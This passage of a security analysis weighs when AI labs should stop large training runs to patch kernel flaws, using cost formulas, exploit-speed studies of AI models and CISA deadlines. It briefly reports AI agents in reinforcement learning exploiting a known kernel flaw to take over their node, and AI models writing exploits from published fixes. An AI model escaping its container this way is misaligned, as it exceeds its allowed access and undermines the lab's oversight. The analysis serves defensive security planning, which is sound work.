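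One reason to wait is that attackers never use most flaws. An update that the Linux supplier SUSE released in June corrected 203 flaws, and Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for the Linux Kernel* (2026) rates only 2% of them as high severity. Waiting also avoids extra restarts, any of which might fail, because one reboot installs every kernel fix in the latest update. However, waiting only makes sense if the next maintenance window is close, and a lab with no planned stops could be waiting for two months.

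### A break-even rule

Stopping now is worthwhile if:

p × L > C

Here p is how much the stop reduces the probability of a compromise, L is the loss from a compromise and C is the cost of stopping.

Suppose a run on 16,000 GPUs stops for 20 hours, about as long as Georgia Tech's shutdown, and that a GPU costs $2.50 an hour. The price is illustrative. The idle GPUs cost:

16,000 × 20 × $2.50 = $800,000

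If a compromise would cost $1 billion, the break-even probability is $800,000 divided by $1 billion, which is 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. Doubling the GPU price would raise the break-even probability to 0.16%. The length of the stop and the size of the loss matter more, because both are uncertain by a factor of about ten.

| Length of stop | Cost of idle GPUs | Break-even for a $100 million loss | For $1 billion | For $10 billion |
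|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 10 minutes | $87,000 | 0.09% | 0.009% | 0.0009% |
| 20 hours | $800,000 | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.008% |

The probability p depends on what the lab would do instead. Let h be the chance per day that an attacker compromises the cluster through this flaw if the lab does nothing, W the number of days until the lab would otherwise install the fix, and m the share of the risk that a mitigation removes. For small probabilities:

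p ≈ h × W × (1 − m)

With the 20-hour stop and the $1 billion loss, stopping now pays if the daily chance of compromise is above these levels:

| What the lab would do instead | Daily chance above which stopping now pays |
|---|---|
| Wait 30 days with no mitigation | 1 in 37,500 |
| Wait 30 days with a mitigation that removes 90% of the risk | 1 in 3,750 |
| Wait 3 days with no mitigation | 1 in 3,750 |
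| Wait 3 days with the same mitigation | 1 in 375 |

A good mitigation and a nearby maintenance window together raise the threshold a hundredfold, so the three positions differ less than they seem to. Someone who wants to stop at once is probably assuming a long wait with no protection, and someone who wants to wait is probably assuming a short one. If the lab can bring forward its next planned stop instead of adding another, it nearly always should, because the extra cost is close to zero.

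The sum leaves out several costs, including lost revenue from delaying a release. If each day of delay cost the lab $10 million, a 20-hour stop would cost another $8.3 million, and the break-even probability would rise from 0.08% to about 0.9%. A faulty patch might also slow training. A 5% slowdown that lasted for a whole 60-day run would waste about $2.9 million of GPU time, so a 10% chance of one adds $290,000 to the expected cost.

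It also leaves out some benefits. During a stop, staff can install all the other waiting fixes and replace weak hardware. Theft could also harm people outside the lab, so a lab that counts only its own losses will stop less often than the public would want.

The biggest uncertainty is the daily chance of compromise, which a lab can only guess. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, but it helps narrow the guess.

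### How quickly do attackers use a fix?

Turning a published fix into a working attack used to take skilled people days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could do it.

Their test on the Windows kernel is the closest to a training cluster's problem. It used 21 flaws that, like Copy Fail, let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Claude Mythos Preview received the compiled program before and after the fix, along with Microsoft's public advisory, but no source code. It produced its first crash in 31 minutes and triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours. It turned eight into complete attacks, at an average cost of about $2,000.

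Linux fixes should be easier to turn into exploits in one respect, because the developers publish them as source code. When the model had the source code for 18 Firefox fixes, it wrote eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla didn't release a version of Firefox with that first fix until 18 days after the fix became public.

These tests covered only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's JavaScript engine alone, and a real attacker also has to find the target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The models Anthropic had publicly released did much worse, even with their safeguards off. The best of them managed two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows attack.

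The results still weaken one common reason for waiting, which is that the vendor rated an attack as unlikely. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be attacked, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. A lab therefore can't rely on a vendor's rating when it decides to leave a flaw open. It also can't expect to finish patching before the first exploit exists, since a kernel patch takes an estimated 7 to 54 hours even with a full stop, and only a mitigation is likely to be fast enough.

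Records of real attacks are more reassuring. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that time. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025, although researchers were publishing far more flaws. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, which is longer than a 60-day run, but it had fallen from 120 days in 2025.

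But Garrity's figures are a poor guide to the risk for a frontier lab. A third of the exploited flaws were in software for managing websites, which training nodes don't run. The count also includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported, and a spy copying a model's weights would try to go unnoticed.

Patching also comes too late for some attacks. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, found that the first attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, but an estimated seven days before it by 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Garrity found that 23% of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published.

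This evidence supports searching for intruders as well as patching. It also shows a problem with stopping the whole run immediately, since rebooting 2,000 nodes erases any traces of intruders in their memory. If a lab suspects that attackers used a flaw before the fix came out, it should copy the memory of at least some nodes before restarting them.

### Thousands of flaws, few emergencies

AI tools have helped researchers find many more flaws. Developers now fix nearly 2,000 in each new version of the Linux kernel, up from about 500, according to TechSpot (2026). In July, the kernel team published 432 CVEs (numbered public records of security flaws) in two days.

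A lab can't stop a run for each of these flaws, and it doesn't need to. The July surge was mostly a backlog. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman explained on the oss-security mailing list that the records had waited for weeks while he travelled. He also described a simple filter, which compares the files each fix changes with the files an operator builds into its kernel. On a normal system, this leaves about 10% of the flaws to consider.

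Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, took this further with a series of Claude models. Alsawaf works on the kernel team of CIQ, a Linux supplier. The models examined all 481 kernel CVEs published between 1 July and about 23 July:

1. A cheap model read the basic facts about each flaw and set aside 214.
2. It then read the code changes for the other 267 and dropped 204.
3. A stronger model studied how an attacker might use the remaining 63 and dropped 36.
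4. The stronger model tried to refute each of the 27 findings that were left.

The triage, which cost $192 in total, identified nine flaws as serious, but only for particular kinds of system. None justified an emergency patch for everyone.

Some of the nine could still matter to a training cluster. One affects nodes that read files over certain network file systems, and could let an attacker who controlled the storage server run code on those nodes. Another lets a malicious virtual machine take over its host on some AMD servers, which would matter more to a cloud company than to a lab with its own hardware. A third affects Linux servers that share storage over iSCSI, which an operator could probably patch without restarting the GPU nodes.

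The method isn't reliable enough to make the decision alone. Later passes showed that earlier ones had overrated two flaws, and a model could just as easily underrate a dangerous one. Severity scores don't solve this problem. Alsawaf points out that Copy Fail's score of 7.8 out of 10 does little to separate it from flaws that hardly affect anyone. Even when a batch contains nothing urgent, an urgent flaw can still turn up that month. Tartu closed its cluster in July to fix an epoll flaw that wasn't among the 481.

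### Can an isolated cluster wait?

Attackers could exploit Copy Fail and most of the other urgent kernel flaws of 2026 only if they could already run a program on the machine. Outsiders can't easily do that on a training cluster with one tenant and no connection to the public internet. In May, Kroah-Hartman called the recent kernel flaws "very minor" because few systems now have untrusted users, according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. On this view, the daily chance of compromise is tiny and the lab can wait to patch.

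The argument is sound for a cluster with no untrusted users or programs, but it is harder to be sure that a cluster has none.

An attacker may already be inside the cluster when a flaw becomes public. SecurityWeek reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) links the increase to espionage groups and insiders who want hidden, long-term access. These are also the attackers most likely to want a frontier model's weights.

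Attackers can combine flaws that don't look urgent individually. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* gives the example of a flaw in a public web server and another in an internal Windows system, which together let an attacker on the internet take control of the internal network. A lab that assesses its training nodes separately from its office computers could miss such a combination.

Among insiders, a kernel patch protects the weights only from those who can run programs on the nodes but can't normally read the checkpoints. An engineer who is allowed to read the checkpoints can copy them without exploiting a kernel flaw. The lab therefore gains more from patching if it has restricted who can read the checkpoints.

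An attacker could also slip malicious code into one of the many open-source packages that training software relies on, and so run it on every node without logging in. Because that code runs inside the training job, it might be able to read the weights immediately. A kernel flaw would still help it hide from monitoring, survive the end of the job or reach other systems, so patching the flaw reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

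The isolation argument is hardest to defend when the cluster runs code written by the model. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the model writes programs, the training system runs them, and the results determine how the weights change. A run may execute huge numbers of programs that no person has read. If they run in containers on the training nodes, a kernel flaw could let one of them take over its node. In the July incident at OpenAI that Nanos and colleagues describe, AI agents used a known kernel flaw in much this way, with no outside attacker involved.

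A lab can avoid much of this risk by running model-written code on separate machines. These machines hold no weights and handle many short tasks, so operators can patch them in small batches while the main run continues. The training nodes are then closer to the isolated cluster that the argument depends on.

Isolation also has to include the management controllers, because keeping outsiders out of the training jobs does not protect a management network that someone can reach from an office laptop. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws in the firmware of these controllers and nine working exploits, and warns that a compromised controller can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet.

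An attacker could alter a model as well as steal its weights. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium have demonstrated how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Weights are harder to steal from a cluster with no route to the internet, but an attacker can alter the model without sending anything out.

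### How often should a run stop?

One 20-hour stop takes up 1.4% of a 60-day run. A lab that stopped for that long every week would lose 12% of its time, or about $6.9 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The table compares 20-hour stops with the stops of 2 hours 10 minutes that a well-prepared lab might achieve.

| How often the run stops | Time lost to 20-hour stops | Time lost to stops of 2 hours 10 minutes |
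|---|---|---|
| Once in 60 days | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| Every 13 days, the rate of kernel emergencies in 2026 | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Every week | 12% | 1.3% |
| Every day | 83% | 9% |

A lab that can patch in two hours could stop every week and still lose less training time in total than it would in one slow emergency. Being able to patch this often is a stronger reason to practise full stops than the time saved in any single emergency.

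The same reasoning that gives the best interval between checkpoints can give a rough interval between patches. Suppose serious flaws appear at a rate of λ per day, and the lab stops every T days and installs all the available fixes. The stops cost C/T per day. Each flaw waits an average of T/2 days for its fix, so the expected loss from compromises is λ × h × L × T/2 per day. The total is lowest when:

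T = √(2C / (λhL))

If a serious flaw appears every 13 days, each unpatched flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of leading to a compromise, and a compromise costs $1 billion, the best interval between stops is 14 days for 20-hour stops and five days for the shorter ones. If the daily chance is ten times lower, the intervals become 46 and 15 days. All these inputs are guesses, and the formula ignores mitigations and delays to a release. But because the formula takes a square root, a tenfold error in the risk changes the interval by a factor of only about three.

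A regular schedule would also follow the kernel developers' advice. Jan Schaumann, who started the July mailing-list discussion, listed three ways of handling updates: installing the latest kernel everywhere on a fixed schedule, reviewing every flaw, or reacting in a panic when one attracts enough attention. He thought that most organisations do the last, and that updating everything was unrealistic in large environments. Kroah-Hartman recommended the fixed schedule and pointed to Android, which updates billions of devices. Android is a weak comparison for a synchronous run, because a phone can restart without interrupting any others. But Kroah-Hartman also expects it to take at least 18 months to deal with the flaws that AI tools are finding, so a lab that plans each stop as an exception will probably have to plan many exceptions.

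### What official guidance asks

In June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced the agency's older patching deadlines with deadlines based on risk. Each deadline depends on four factors: whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether it gives them total control, and whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network. Federal agencies had to update their processes by 9 August and must meet the new deadlines from 7 December, according to Securin. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but CISA encourages them to follow it.

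The deadlines below are for flaws that give total control. They come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Attackers have used it | They can automate it | Machine that outsiders can't reach | Publicly exposed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a search for intruders | 3 days, plus a search for intruders |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, plus a search for intruders |
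| No | Yes | 60 days | 3 days |
| No | No | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

CISA gives isolated machines more time in three of the four cases, but no extra time in the worst one. Copy Fail would probably get 14 days on a private training cluster, because an attacker must first get onto the node some other way. CISA set the same deadline in May under the older rules. In August, it gave agencies two weeks to fix an old flaw that attackers can exploit only from inside a machine, but three days to fix two flaws in more exposed systems, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

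If attackers have not exploited a flaw and cannot exploit it automatically, a lab following these rules could finish a 60-day run before patching. That would cover a large share of cases. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA's first analysis at one large agency found that over 60% of flaws could wait for the next upgrade and only 1% needed a fix within three days.

A well-prepared lab could patch a kernel or driver within the three-day deadline by fully stopping the run, but probably not firmware, which takes an estimated 4 to 15 days. Waiting for a supplier makes the deadline even harder to meet. CIQ's *Three days to remediate* explains that the three days start when CISA lists the flaw or an agency finds it on a machine, even if no patch exists. Until it can patch, a lab could disconnect the affected machines or apply a mitigation.

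Under CISA's guidance, agencies should also decide within two hours of a flaw's listing whether the shortest deadline applies. For the most urgent flaws, they should next collect evidence from system memory before installing the patch, and finish both within 24 hours, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

NIST, the US standards agency, has security guidance for large computing clusters. The final version, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), adapts 60 standard security controls to high-performance computing and lists AI training among the uses it covers. The public draft, *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), noted that long jobs may outlast an organisation's patching deadline and called for "special handling" in such cases, but it didn't define the term or set a number of days. It also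 noted that a test system as large as the real one is often impractical, so some faults will appear only after a patch reaches production.
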